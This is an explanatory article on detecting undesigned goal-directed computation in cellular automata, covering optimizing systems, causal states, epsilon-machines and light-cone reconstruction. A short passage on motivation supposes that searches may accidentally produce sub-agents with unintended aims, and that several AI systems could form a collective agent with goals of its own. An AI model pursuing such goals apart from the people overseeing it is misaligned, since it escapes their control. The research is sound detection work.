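# Detecting emergent goal-directed computation in systems with no designed agent

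## What is there to detect when nobody designed an agent?

Emergent goal-directed computation is behaviour in which many simple parts, each following a fixed rule, together reach the same outcome by different routes as circumstances change, although nobody designed the system to do so. Work on detecting it draws on the theory of agency, dynamical systems theory and computational mechanics, a branch of physics that infers hidden computational structure from data. Much of this work uses toy worlds whose complete rules fit in a few lines, so researchers can rule out an unseen designer or an unknown force as the cause of a puzzling pattern.

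### Cellular automata and their recordings

The usual toy world is a cellular automaton: a grid of cells, each in one of a few states, all of which update together in discrete steps by one fixed rule that looks only at nearby cells. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* introduces the idea with a row of students. A student wears a hat to the next class if exactly one of her two neighbours is wearing one now. Write 1 for a hat and 0 for none, start with a single hat in the middle, and the first five classes look like this:

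```
000010000
000101000
001000100
010101010
100000001
```

On a wider row the pattern grows into triangles nested inside triangles, though the rule concerns only a student's immediate neighbours.

A rule of this type specifies an outcome for each of the eight possible triples of a cell and its two neighbours, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such rules. Stephen Wolfram, who classified them in the 1980s, numbered each one by reading its eight outcomes as a binary number. The hat rule's outcomes, from triple 111 down to 000, are 01011010, which is 90 in decimal, so it is called "Rule 90".

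A cellular automaton is a dynamical system, meaning that it has a state that changes over time as a function of the state itself. Here the state is the whole row of digits, and the block above is a recording of successive states from one starting point. Recordings of real systems usually have missing variables and noise in the rest, but even a perfect recording can omit much of what the rule does. On an unbounded row, Rule 90 never produces two adjacent 1s when started from a single 1, so the triples 011, 110 and 111 never appear in the recording. Seven other rules (18, 26, 82, 146, 154, 210 and 218) differ from Rule 90 only on those triples, so they produce exactly the same recording from the same start.

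The best-known cellular automaton is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway introduced in 1970. It runs on a square grid where each cell is live or dead and has eight neighbours. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three neighbours are live. A live cell stays alive if two or three neighbours are live, and otherwise dies. Random starting boards soon produce recognisable patterns. A glider is a group of five live cells that re-forms one cell further along the diagonal every four steps. An eater is a stationary pattern that can destroy a glider on contact and then regain its own shape.

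Enthusiasts have assembled such pieces into logic gates and whole computers, and Life can carry out any computation that a general-purpose computer can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that no general algorithm can therefore decide from a starting board whether the pattern will eventually die out. Knowing the rule completely is thus not enough to know what will appear. Conway thought it probable that a large enough random board would, after a long time, come to hold "intelligent, self-reproducing animals". No one would have put them there, so there would be no list of which cells they occupied.

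### Agents with labels and agents without

Most formal theories of agency start from an agent whose parts are already labeled. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, a man playing a video game, who learns about the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. The mathematical counterpart is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent. At step *k*, AIXI emits an action *a*ₖ, and the environment returns an observation *o*ₖ and a reward *r*ₖ. AIXI chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. To compute that expectation, it considers every computable environment consistent with its history and gives an environment whose program is ℓ bits long the weight 2^(−ℓ). AIXI's definition specifies its output (*a*), its inputs (*o* and *r*) and its objective (the sum of the *r*s), so nobody needs a detector to find them.

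Alexei's counterpart, Emmy, lives inside the environment she is trying to change. She has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her surroundings, and is made of the same sort of parts. An undesigned agent on a Life board would be in the same position, with the added difficulty that no one has identified it. The cells of a Life computer follow the same rule as the cells of the debris around it, and none of them is labeled as a sensor or a goal.

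It is also unclear whether such a thing could act at all. *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (Biehl and Polani, 2017) starts from the common definition of agents as entities that act, perceive and are goal-directed, then points out that the transition rule of a cellular automaton already determines everything, which seems to leave an entity inside it nothing to do. On this view, "the pattern moved out of the way" is just a summary of many cell updates. The summary may still be useful for prediction, and much of the argument about undesigned agents is about how useful it has to be before anyone should take it seriously.

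One practical reason to build a detector is that agents may arise without anyone having designed their interface with the rest of the world. Demski and Garrabrant warn about "spinning up sub-agents by accident". Any search through a space of possibilities rich enough to contain agents may find one, and its aims need not match those of whoever ran the search. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, describe a related danger, that several simpler AI systems might inadvertently form a collective agent with goals distinct from those of any member. In both cases an engineer could inspect every designed component and miss the agent, because it is not one of them.

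### Flint's definition of an optimizing system

Scanning a system's history for emergent features requires some idea of what to look for. One candidate is the optimizing system, which Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines as a system that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and that keeps this tendency despite perturbations. Flint applies the definition to a whole closed system without first dividing it into an agent and an environment, so it suits systems in which no agent has been labelled.

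A ball in a valley qualifies. The basin is every position in the valley, the target is the bottom, and the ball still ends there if someone pushes it on its way down. This tendency has limits, since the ball would stop rolling if it were reshaped into a cube. Adding a robot built to move the ball to the bottom would make the system more robust, because the robot could also lift the ball over a barrier, but it would add weak points, such as the robot's memory.

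A satellite in orbit does not qualify. After a nudge it follows a different orbit and has no tendency to return to the old one. (Flint later lists a satellite as an example of a limit cycle, an attractor in which a system settles into a repeating loop. For an idealised orbit the first verdict is the right one, since the nudged satellite simply repeats its new loop.)

Daniel Filan uses a bottle cap as a test case because some definitions of optimization would absurdly count it as an optimizer. A cap keeps water molecules inside a bottle, and the arrangements with all the water inside are a small fraction of those possible. Flint's definition excludes the cap for two reasons, which he treats as the same point. The basin and the target are the same set, so nothing evolves from a larger set into a smaller one. And if someone moves a molecule outside the bottle, the molecule has no tendency to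 go back in.

A computation can also be an optimizing system. Flint's example is a short program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. It repeatedly computes the slope of (*x*² − 2)² at its current estimate *x* and takes a small step downhill. At *x* = 1 the slope is −4 and the step size is 0.001, so the next estimate is 1.004. If the estimate is overwritten while the program runs, the program starts correcting the change. Flint takes the basin to be every number the computer can represent, but the basin of the code he gives is smaller. Starting from −1, the program converges on minus the square root of two. At 0 the slope is zero, so the program stops at once, and from 100 each step overshoots by more than the last. The program is still an optimizing system, but its basin runs only from just above 0 to somewhere short of 16, so the basin needs to be measured even for a program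 a few lines long.

Flint's treatment of billiard balls raises a harder problem, because the same table passes or fails his test depending on which variables the observer uses to describe it. He rejects a table of colliding balls because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. That is correct if a configuration lists only positions. If it also includes velocities, the states in which every ball is at rest are a tiny part of the total, and friction brings the table to one of them from almost any start and after almost any nudge, so the table passes.

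A critical review published with the essay argues more generally that Flint has defined what dynamical systems theory already calls an attractor. The reviewer says the clause about perturbations adds nothing, since a perturbation that leaves the system inside the basin cannot stop it reaching the target. An agent, by contrast, must steer towards an outcome in a whole class of worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in, which the reviewer says takes learning. The reviewer adds that agency can still arise in systems that nobody explicitly designed to have it. In *Defining optimization*, the research group Dovetail accepts that simple attractors count as optimizers, if dull ones, and treats agents as the more interesting class. Dovetail also acknowledges that no formal definition is generally accepted, and that a definition might settle in principle whether a system is optimizing without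 giving anyone a workable way to find out.

Flint does not equate optimizing systems with goal-directed agents either: he counts a tree as an optimizing system but not as a goal-directed agent. He also grades optimizing systems by properties such as robustness and retargetability, which is how easily a small change can give a system a new target. For a detector, the definition works best as a first filter, because it excludes bottle caps and satellites but lets through both a rolling ball and anything that deserves to be called an agent.

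### Can a small region steer a large one?

Flint has also asked what steering would look like inside the Game of Life. On a board 10³⁰ cells on a side, someone can set the starting state of a square in one corner, 10²⁰ cells on a side, which is one part in 10²⁰ of the area. The remaining cells start at random, and the person cannot see them. Flint's control question is whether any starting state for the corner will make the whole board resemble a smiley face after 10⁶⁰ steps.

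The puzzle needs two adjustments to be fair. First, the target has to be simple and approximate, because for any given filling of the rest of the board, the corner offers at most 2^(10⁴⁰) choices, while the board has 2^(10⁶⁰) possible states, so most final states are out of reach. Second, the random part might contain the same corner pattern rotated 180 degrees, with everything else empty. The board would then stay symmetric forever and never show an upright face. Flint therefore asks for success on some large share of random fillings, not all of them.

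He suggests trying to solve the problem by building an AI in the corner, with sensors, hypotheses and a goal. More boldly, he conjectures that any pattern that gains this kind of control over a region much larger than itself does so through perception, cognition and action that are recognisably AI-like. Critics replied that random debris has the same statistics everywhere, so a fixed debris-clearing routine with a drawing machine behind it might be enough. By late 2021 Life enthusiasts had made real progress on clearing random debris, though they had not yet proved that any mechanism worked. The objection is a good one because the designer of the corner knows the rules and the odds in advance and can build everything the machine needs into the starting pattern, leaving it nothing to learn. If such a machine is possible, control over a large region shows that something is steering the board,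 but not whether that something is an agent.

The amount of control available also depends on the automaton's rule. Janzing (2010), in *Is there a physically universal cellular automaton or Hamiltonian?*, considered control in the opposite direction, by the surroundings over a region. He called an automaton physically universal if, for any finite region and any transformation of its contents, some arrangement of the cells outside will carry out that transformation. Luke Schaeffer constructed a two-dimensional example in 2014, and Salo and Törmä (2015) constructed a one-dimensional one in *A One-Dimensional Physically Universal Cellular Automaton*. Life lacks the property in its exact form, because some Life patterns have no predecessor, so no machinery could produce them. An automaton that can run any computation may therefore still limit what a computer built in it can do to its surroundings.

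### Structure, boundaries and pursuit

Detecting an agent that nobody designed involves three tasks. The first is to find structure in a recording, meaning regularities that carry information forward, such as gliders among debris. Computational mechanics formalizes this structure as causal states. The second is to find the boundary of a candidate agent by identifying which cells belong to it at each moment and what passes in and out. The third is to show that the candidate pursues a goal.

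Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. A glider has obvious structure, and its five cells are easy to separate from their surroundings, but like the satellite, it does not return to its old course after a disturbance that leaves it intact on a new one. In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017), Biehl offers tentative formal definitions of entities, actions and perceptions in systems of this kind, but explicitly makes no proposal for goal-directedness. A tree is the reverse case. It can sprout a new trunk after losing one and grow back to full size, but Flint can find no part of it that optimizes the rest.

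It is difficult to show that a system is pursuing a goal, partly because goals are so easy to invent. The blog post *Draft: Detecting optimization* states the paradox that if any ranking of states can serve as a target, an observer can describe any trajectory as strongly optimizing for whatever state it ended in. The five-line recording of Rule 90 ends with a hat at each end of the row and none between. Someone could claim that this was the goal all along, and nothing in the recording would contradict it. To test the claim, an observer would at least need to see what the row does from other starting points.

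## How is hidden computational structure inferred from data?

Researchers in computational mechanics look for structure by working out what an observer must remember about a system's past to predict its future as well as possible. *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (Crutchfield, 2017) traces the field to a difficulty that Crutchfield and other physicists met in the 1980s. They had learned to fit equations of motion directly to measurements of chaotic systems, but this worked only when they happened to choose a mathematical form that suited the system, and a failed fit did not indicate where to find a better one. Anyone who searches a recording for an agent that nobody designed has the same difficulty, since there is no blueprint to show what form the agent would take. The method that Crutchfield and others have developed since 1989 starts from a rule for sorting pasts, which assumes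 very little about the mechanism that produced them.

### Causal states

Take a recording of one variable as a string of symbols, such as 0s and 1s. The theory treats the string as a sample from a process, which is a full set of probabilities for every string that the system could produce. Cut the string at any moment, and everything before the cut is the past and everything after it is the future. Two pasts are causally equivalent if they give the same probabilities for the future:

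past A ~ past B if and only if Pr(future | past A) = Pr(future | past B)

The equality must hold for futures of every length. A causal state is a class of equivalent pasts.

Repeated flips of a fair coin have a single causal state, because heads and tails are equally likely whatever came before. A string that alternates 010101... forever has two causal states. Every past that ends in 0 is followed by 1010..., and every past that ends in 1 is followed by 0101..., so an observer needs to remember only the last symbol to predict the rest.

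Causal states can be inferred by observing a system without intervening in it, so they are "causal" only in a weak sense. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, adopt a probabilistic version of the weakest notion of cause they can find, David Hume's, on which one kind of event causes another if the second always follows the first. A falling barometer would therefore help define the causal states of a weather record, even though pushing the needle down does not bring rain.

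### The ε-machine

Causal states and the transitions between them form a state machine. Suppose two pasts belong to the same causal state and a 1 follows each. The two extended pasts must also share a state. If some continuation were more likely after one extended past than the other, then a 1 followed by that continuation would also be more likely after the corresponding original past, and the original pasts would not be equivalent. The current state and the next symbol therefore determine the next state, a property called unifilarity.

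The ε-machine of a process consists of its causal states and the probabilities of moving between them. For states *i* and *j* and a symbol *s*, the transition probability is

T⁽ˢ⁾ᵢⱼ = Pr(the next symbol is *s* and the next state is *j* | the current state is *i*)

The ε-machine is a type of hidden Markov model, a standard statistical model in which unseen states emit visible symbols. It is unifilar, meaning that the current state and the emitted symbol determine the next state. In a general hidden Markov model, the same state and symbol can lead to several next states, so an observer who knew the state could lose track of it.

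Two numbers summarise the machine, and both rest on Shannon's entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For a variable that takes its *i*th value with probability *p*ᵢ, the entropy is

H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has none. The entropy rate *h* is the entropy of a long string divided by its length, in the limit of ever longer strings. It equals the uncertainty about the next symbol that remains when the observer knows the whole past, and an ε-machine gives it as an average over the causal states σ:

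*h* = Σ Pr(σ) × H[next symbol | σ]

The statistical complexity *C* is the entropy of the causal states themselves, which is the average information that they hold about the past:

*C* = −Σ Pr(σ) log₂ Pr(σ)

The coin has an entropy rate of 1 bit per symbol and a complexity of 0, because remembering past flips doesn't help predict the next one. The alternating string has an entropy rate of 0 and a complexity of 1 bit, because the observer has to remember which phase it is in. Unlike a tradition that defined structure as the absence of disorder, Shalizi and Crutchfield therefore treat structure and randomness as separate properties, and a process can have a lot of both.

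### The even process

The standard small example with both is the even process, in which 1s come only in blocks of even length. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* describes how to generate it: after every 0 and every completed pair of 1s, a fair coin toss decides whether the next symbol is 0 or 1, and if it is 1, another 1 follows.

To predict this process, an observer needs to know only whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even (state E, which includes none at all) or odd (state O). Here is a short stretch with the state after each symbol:

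```
symbol   0 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 0
state    E O E E O E O E E E
```

The complete ε-machine has three transitions:

```
from E:  emit 0 with probability 1/2 and stay in E
         emit 1 with probability 1/2 and go to O
from O:  emit 1 with probability 1   and go to E
```

The process can enter O only from E, and does so on half of its visits there, so Pr(O) is half of Pr(E). Since the two probabilities add up to 1, the process spends 2/3 of its time in E and 1/3 in O. The next symbol is a fair coin flip in E and certain in O, so the entropy rate is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 2/3 bit per symbol. The statistical complexity is −(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3), or about 0.918 bits.

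A more obvious way to predict a string is to look up its last few symbols in a table. With a window of three symbols, the table for the even process would be:

| Last three symbols | Probability that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|
| 000, 100, 110 or 011 | 1/2 |
| 001 or 101 | 0 |
| 111 | 1/4 |

(The string 010 never occurs.) Pasts in the top row are in state E, and pasts in the middle row are in state O. The bottom row corresponds to neither state, because the block of 1s began at or before the edge of the window and the observer cannot tell whether the count is odd or even. The observer has to average over the two cases, which gives 1/4, although the true probability is always 1/2 or 0. With this window, such moments make up a third of the record.

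A longer window makes the problem rarer but doesn't remove it. A ten-symbol window is all 1s about 3% of the time, and the table then gives a probability of 1/3 that the next symbol is 0, which is again wrong in every case. Averaged over all ten-symbol windows, the uncertainty about the next symbol is 0.6745 bits instead of 0.6667, and the excess halves with every two symbols added to the window. It reaches zero only in the limit, as *Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part II* (2017) also finds. The ten-symbol table already needs 232 rows, one for each string that can occur. An observer with the two-state machine makes no avoidable error after seeing a single 0.

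The same difficulty arises in describing the even process by the strings it never produces. The strings 010, 01110, 0111110 and so on are all impossible, and no finite list covers them. Crutchfield and Jurgens (2025), in *Agentic Information Theory*, contrast this with the golden mean process, where the only forbidden string is 00 and everything else is random. Its causal states also have probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, so it has the same entropy rate and statistical complexity as the even process. But an observer needs only its last symbol to know the odds of the next, because a 0 is always followed by a 1, and a 1 is followed by either symbol with equal probability.

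| Process | Entropy rate *h* (bits per symbol) | Statistical complexity *C* (bits) | Window needed for exact prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 | 0 | none |
| Alternating 0101 | 0 | 1 | 1 symbol |
| Golden mean | 2/3 | 0.918 | 1 symbol |
| Even | 2/3 | 0.918 | no finite window is enough |

The golden mean process and the even process are the same mechanism observed in different ways. Writing 1 for E and 0 for O in the state row above gives 1011010111, which is a golden mean sequence because O never follows O. An observer who could record the hidden state would need to remember only one symbol, while an observer who records the emitted symbols may have to look back arbitrarily far. An analyst cannot see this difference from two summary numbers and has to examine the machine as well.

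### What Shalizi and Crutchfield proved

Many people had used ε-machines for a decade before Shalizi and Crutchfield published the first full proof justifying their privileged status. The proof compares causal states with every other way of sorting pasts into classes. S denotes the causal state, and R denotes the class that an alternative scheme assigns.

They first proved sufficiency, which means that no rival predicts better. For any length *L*,

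H[next *L* symbols | R] ≥ H[next *L* symbols | S]

A causal state gives the same probabilities for the future as the entire past does, and no summary of the past can contain more information about the future than the past itself.

The next theorem is minimality, which means that any rival that predicts equally well has at least as much statistical complexity. A class that mixed pasts from E and O would have to average their predictions, as the window 111 does, and would lose accuracy. Each class in an equally accurate scheme must therefore lie inside a single causal state (leaving aside pasts of zero probability). The rival may subdivide causal states, but that uses more memory. For example, splitting E into "the last symbol was 0" and "a pair of 1s has just ended" gives three classes including O, each with probability 1/3. This scheme stores log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits and predicts no better than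 the machine that stores 0.918 bits.

Finally, the causal states are unique. Any other set of states with the same accuracy and complexity is the same set under different names, except perhaps on a set of pasts whose total probability is zero. In the even process, an infinite past of only 1s is one such exception. It contains no 0 from which to start counting, so the number of 1s since the last 0 can't be classed as even or odd.

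These results are about predicting futures of every length. Shalizi and Crutchfield note that an observer predicting only the next few symbols may do just as well with fewer states, by merging pasts whose futures diverge only later. They also prove that the information a past shares with its future can be smaller than the statistical complexity, so a process may need more memory than the correlations in its output suggest. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) reports that the golden mean process has about 0.25 bits of shared information and a complexity of 0.918 bits.

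The proofs also require assumptions that real recordings seldom fully satisfy. The analyst must know the exact probability of every string, the values and time steps must be discrete, and the record must be a time series with no spatial extent. Predictions may use only the process's own past, although the ε-transducer relaxes this condition for systems with inputs by predicting outputs for every possible input. The process must also be stationary, meaning that the probability of any given string doesn't change over time.

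The assumption of stationarity fits steering poorly, because a system's statistics change as it moves toward an outcome. In Alex Flint's example of a ball rolling into a valley, the ball's motion is not stationary during the descent. Once the ball comes to rest, its record is constant, with one causal state, no entropy and no complexity. Shalizi and Crutchfield thought they could formally extend most of their results to non-stationary processes, but were unsure how substantive the extensions would be.

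### Light cones

A cellular automaton violates the assumption about spatial extent. One could treat each complete row as a single symbol and look for causal states as before. However, a row of 100 two-state cells has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible configurations, so no recording could include more than a tiny fraction of them. Rupe and Crutchfield (2018), in *Local Causal States and Discrete Coherent Structures*, accept that this global ε-machine exists but judge it intractable in practice.

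Their alternative gives every cell at every moment its own past and future. Influence in a cellular automaton travels at a limited speed *c*, which is one cell per step for rules like Rule 90. The past light cone of a cell at position *r* and time *t* contains every cell that could have influenced it, along with the cell itself. The future light cone contains every cell that it could influence:

past light cone: all cells (*r*′, *t*′) with *t*′ ≤ *t* and |*r*′ − *r*| ≤ *c*(*t* − *t*′)

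future light cone: all cells (*r*′, *t*′) with *t*′ > *t* and |*r*′ − *r*| ≤ *c*(*t*′ − *t*)

In practice the analyst cuts both off at some depth. With a depth of two steps each way, the cells of the past light cone (P) and future light cone (F) are:

```
t−2   P P P P P
t−1   . P P P .
t     . . P . .
t+1   . F F F .
t+2   F F F F F
```

A local causal state is then a class of past light cones that all give the same probabilities for the future light cone:

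past cone A ~ past cone B if and only if Pr(future cone | past cone A) = Pr(future cone | past cone B)

Probabilities are needed even though the automaton follows a deterministic rule, because the future light cone also depends on cells outside the past light cone. Under the hat rule, for example, what a student wears to the next class depends on what her two neighbours are wearing now, and her past light cone does not include that. The deterministic rule does limit the number of possible past light cones. The nine P cells in the diagram have 2⁹ = 512 conceivable fillings, but the five in the top row fix the other four, so at most 2⁵ = 32 can occur.

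Neighbourhoods of other shapes would also give local predictions, but Shalizi, Haslinger and colleagues (2005), in *Automatic Filters for the Detection of Coherent Structure in Spatiotemporal Systems*, prefer light cones because they have two mathematical properties that other shapes do not in general have. First, the local causal states of all the cells in a region together keep all the information that the cells' past light cones hold about the region's future, even when the region is the whole grid. Second, the state at an earlier point and the newly visible part of a later point's past light cone together determine the state at the later point, much as an ε-machine's current state and the next symbol determine its next state.

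### Reconstruction, step by step

The definitions use exact probabilities, but an analyst has only a recording. *DisCo* (Rupe, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes a procedure, implemented as software, for estimating local causal states from large scientific data sets, including video of Jupiter's clouds.

The analyst first lists the contents of the past and future light cones of each point in the recording as a pair. Points in the first and last three steps are left out if the light cones are three steps deep, because one of their cones is incomplete. A recording 1,000 cells wide and 1,000 steps long, with edges that wrap around, therefore yields 994,000 pairs.

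When cells hold 0s and 1s, identical past light cones recur, and the analyst can count them without grouping them first. But no light cone repeats exactly if the cells hold real numbers, such as wind speeds, so Rupe and colleagues group similar past light cones into clusters, and separately do the same for future light cones. This assumes that past light cones with similar values have nearly the same future probabilities. When measuring how close two light cones are, they also give less weight to cells far from the present, so that the cells' influence fades gradually instead of ending abruptly at the chosen depth.

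The analyst next counts how often each future light cone followed each past light cone (or cluster of them), then divides by the total for that past to estimate each future's probability. Pooling counts from the whole recording assumes that the same past gives each future the same probability at every place and time. Shalizi and colleagues instead estimate the probabilities separately for each time step and pool only across space. This eases the stationarity problem because the estimates can follow a system that is still changing, but it leaves fewer examples for each estimate.

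The analyst then groups pasts that give similar probabilities for what comes next. Estimated probabilities almost never match exactly, so both teams use a chi-squared test, which checks whether two sets of counts differ by more than chance would explain. Shalizi and colleagues take the pasts in random order and assign the first to a new state. They add each later past to the first existing state from which it does not differ significantly, then update that state's probabilities to the weighted average of its members'. If a past differs significantly from every existing state, they create a new state for it.

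Suppose only two future light cones, F and G, are possible. Past A occurs 100 times, and F follows it 52 times. A starts the first state. Past B also occurs 100 times, and F follows it 47 times. The chi-squared value for the difference is 0.5, far below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level, so B joins A's state. Together, A and B are followed by F 99 times out of 200. F follows past C 70 times out of 100. The chi-squared value for the difference between C and the pooled counts is 11.4, which is above the threshold, so C starts a second state.

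The test has a built-in bias, since it merges pasts whenever it fails to find a difference. Pasts that occur only a handful of times will therefore tend to merge whatever their true futures are, and about one comparison in twenty between truly equivalent pasts will separate them by chance. The order in which the pasts arrive also affects the result, which is why Shalizi and colleagues shuffle them. They report that with enough data the procedure converges on the correct states whatever the order or the significance level. (How much data is enough is a separate problem.)

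The last step is to go back over the recording and replace each cell's value with the label of its local causal state.

### The map and the machine

This procedure produces a map and a predictive model. The map has the same layout as the original recording, with each point labeled by its state. The labels only identify states, so the size of a label's number has no meaning. The model lists the pasts that belong to each state and the probabilities of what follows. For a single time series, this model is the ε-machine, including its transitions.

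Shalizi and colleagues turn the map into a picture by assigning each point the value −log₂ Pr(σ), where σ is its state, so rarer states get higher values. The average over all points is the statistical complexity. Rupe and Crutchfield object that such a picture only helps people spot structures by eye and cannot be used to distinguish two kinds of structure. The objection is fair, since different states that are equally rare get the same value. The labelled map keeps those states distinct, so it is a better starting point for a detector that must run without human inspection.

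The map and the machine both depend on several choices by the analyst as well as on the data. One choice is the significance level for merging pasts, which both teams set at 5% by convention. A stricter level, such as 1%, would merge more pasts and give a simpler machine, while a looser one would split states that belong together.

The inferred states also depend on how much of the past is used. Shalizi and colleagues found that a past depth of two was often sufficient for one-dimensional automata with two-state cells, meaning that deeper light cones gave the same states, but one rule needed a depth of five. No depth would be fully sufficient for the even process. Applying the merging procedure to its three-symbol table would give the states E and O plus a spurious third state for 111. *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020) reports a similar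 outcome from a more sophisticated method, which recovered the two true states from data along with a temporary one. The extra state represents an observer who has not yet seen a 0. It is harmless if the analyst recognises this, but in an unfamiliar system the analyst could mistake it for newly discovered structure.

Some analysts use a formula to choose the history length. *Characterizing Agent-Based Model Dynamics via ε-Machines and Kolmogorov-Style Complexity* (2025) uses the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The analyst still sets the maximum length.

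The analyst must also choose how to turn continuous measurements into discrete ones. Rupe and colleagues compared two clustering algorithms for this step. K-Means sorts the light cones into a number of clusters that the analyst fixes in advance. Later steps only merge clusters, so that number is also the maximum number of local causal states. It was eight in their run on simulated climate data. DBSCAN determines the number of clusters from the density of the data, but the analyst has to define what counts as dense. For real-valued data, the number of states therefore depends partly on the settings, and a change in that number between two recordings means little unless the settings were the same.

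Choosing which variables to record comes before any of this and has the widest consequences. *Temporal Memory in Repeating Fast Radio Bursts* (2026) reconstructs ε-machines for astronomical sources that emit brief flashes of radio waves, using symbols that stand for the waiting times between bursts. These machines can capture memory in the timing, but not a regularity that appears only in the bursts' brightness. The theorems guarantee the best predictor of the recorded variables, and the golden mean and even processes show that one mechanism can have very different predictors depending on which of its variables are recorded.

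## What have these tools found in cellular automata?

The hat rule is one of the 256 elementary cellular automata. These rules are a good test for local causal states because an older, exact analysis already describes many of them. James Hanson and James Crutchfield developed that analysis in the early 1990s. It divides a recording into domains, which are regular background patterns, and particles, which are localised, persistent breaks in those patterns.

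In the older analysis, a domain is a set of rows that the rule maps onto itself after some number of steps, and that stays the same when every row shifts sideways by some fixed distance. To find one, an analyst guesses a pattern, writes it as a small state machine, applies the rule to the whole machine and checks whether the result is the same machine. This check is exact but requires the rule. Local causal states can be found from a recording alone, so comparing the two methods shows how much an analyst can recover without the rule.

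### Rule 18

Under Rule 18, a cell becomes 1 if it is now 0 and exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and otherwise becomes 0. Recordings from random starts look like noise, but most of each recording belongs to a domain in which every other cell is 0 and the cells in between can be either 0 or 1.

This pattern lasts because the fixed and free cells swap places at every step, forming a checkerboard in space and time. Each free cell sits between two 0s, and the rule turns both 000 and 010 into 0, so every free cell becomes 0. Each fixed 0 sits between two free cells and becomes 1 if exactly one of them is 1.

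Two 1s are never adjacent in this domain, so Rule 18 acts there exactly like Rule 90, the hat rule. Rule 90 is additive, which means that running two starting rows separately and adding the results cell by cell (with 1 + 1 = 0) gives the same result as running the sum of the two rows. Additivity allows algebraic shortcuts. Rupe and Crutchfield (2019), in *Spacetime Symmetries, Invariant Sets, and Additive Subdynamics of Cellular Automata*, report that many domains are additive in this way but give a counterexample, so additivity cannot be the definition of a domain.

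Particles appear where two stretches of the domain are out of step. Within the domain, successive 1s always have an odd number of 0s between them, so an even number (including none) marks a particle. Here are four steps of Rule 18, with the domain replaced by dots on the right:

```
000101000010001000     .....100001.......
001000100101010100     ......1001........
010101011000000010     .......11.........
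100000000100000101     1000000001........
```

Over longer runs, these particles wander left and right like random walkers, and when two meet, they annihilate each other. The rule is deterministic, so the randomness comes from the starting row.

Rupe and Crutchfield first computed local causal states for a recording that started inside the domain, using past light cones eight steps deep. They found two states arranged in a checkerboard, one on every fixed 0 and the other on every free cell. This pattern isn't visible in the raw recording because a free cell with value 0 looks the same as a fixed 0.

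With random starts, more than the particles remained after Rupe and Crutchfield removed the domain's states. They left the explanation to future work and had to add a further filter that kept only localised, persistent groups of states. The last two rows above show the remaining disagreement with the older analysis. The particle grows from 2 cells to 10 in a single step, although influence travels only one cell per step. The older analysis permits such jumps because it scans each row separately, while light cones exclude them. Once Rupe and Crutchfield applied the same speed limit to the older method's particles, the two results agreed closely.

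### Rules 54 and 110

Rule 54 has a more orderly domain, in which rows of repeating 0001 alternate with rows of repeating 1110. Rupe and Crutchfield found eight local causal states there, which correspond exactly to the eight states in the older analysis.

Four kinds of particle appear against this background. Two stay in place, one moves left and one moves right. The moving ones are hard to see in the raw recording because each is only a slip between the background's two phases. When a left-mover meets a right-mover, they form one of the stationary particles. The map of local causal states shows that this particle contains several of the states that made up the two movers and has its own phase slip, so Rupe and Crutchfield describe it as a bound state of the pair. Both methods find the same particles with the same rhythms, but a one-way scan with the older method covers only about half of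 a particle's width, whereas the local causal states cover all of it.

Rule 110 is the only elementary rule that mathematicians have proved can perform any computation. Its domain, which repeats every 14 cells and every 7 steps, has 14 local causal states. Filtering out the domain exposes several of the particles that the proof uses.

No theorem guarantees that the two definitions of a domain coincide. Rupe and Crutchfield found that the definitions agreed for every known domain they tested, each time in a recording that started from a row already inside the domain. This is good evidence that local causal states can confirm a domain, but weaker evidence that they would reveal an unknown one in an arbitrary recording.

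### Automata evolved to find the majority

The strongest positive result comes from automata that perform a recognisable task. In *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*, Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das (1998) used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, to look for rules that determine whether a ring of 149 cells started with more 1s or more 0s. Within 298 steps, every cell had to become 1 if 1s were in the majority at the start, and 0 otherwise.

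The task would be trivial for a program that could count the 1s, but each cell's next state depended only on its own state and those of three neighbours on each side. The obvious rule, in which each cell takes the majority state of its seven-cell neighbourhood, scored zero because it quickly produces solid blocks of 0s and 1s that then stop changing.

A seven-cell neighbourhood can be filled in 2⁷ = 128 ways, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible rules. Each run began with 100 of them. In every generation, the algorithm scored each rule by the fraction of 100 new starting rows that it classified correctly, kept the best 20 and bred 80 more by recombining and mutating them. After 100 generations, the researchers tested the results on 10,000 rows filled as if by fair coin flips. These rows are especially hard to classify because they have nearly equal numbers of cells in each state.

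The 300 runs produced three types of strategy. The accuracies below are for one example of each:

| Strategy | Runs | Accuracy, 149 cells | Accuracy, 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the same answer almost every time | 11 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Expand any sufficiently large block of one value | 280 | 0.656 | 0.504 |
| Use particles | 9 | 0.775 | 0.728 |

By 1998 other researchers had evolved a rule that scored 0.863 on a ring of 149 cells. Mathematicians have proved that no rule of this kind can be perfect on rings of every size.

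In the rule that scored 0.775, Crutchfield and colleagues identified three domains: all 0s, all 1s and a checkerboard of alternating 0s and 1s. After filtering these out, they could list the boundaries between them and how fast each one moved:

| Left of the boundary | Right of the boundary | Cells per step (positive is rightward) |
|---|---|---|
| 0s | 1s | splits at once, with a checkerboard in the gap |
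| 1s | 0s | 0 |
| 0s | checkerboard | −1 |
| checkerboard | 1s | +1 |
| 1s | checkerboard | +3 |
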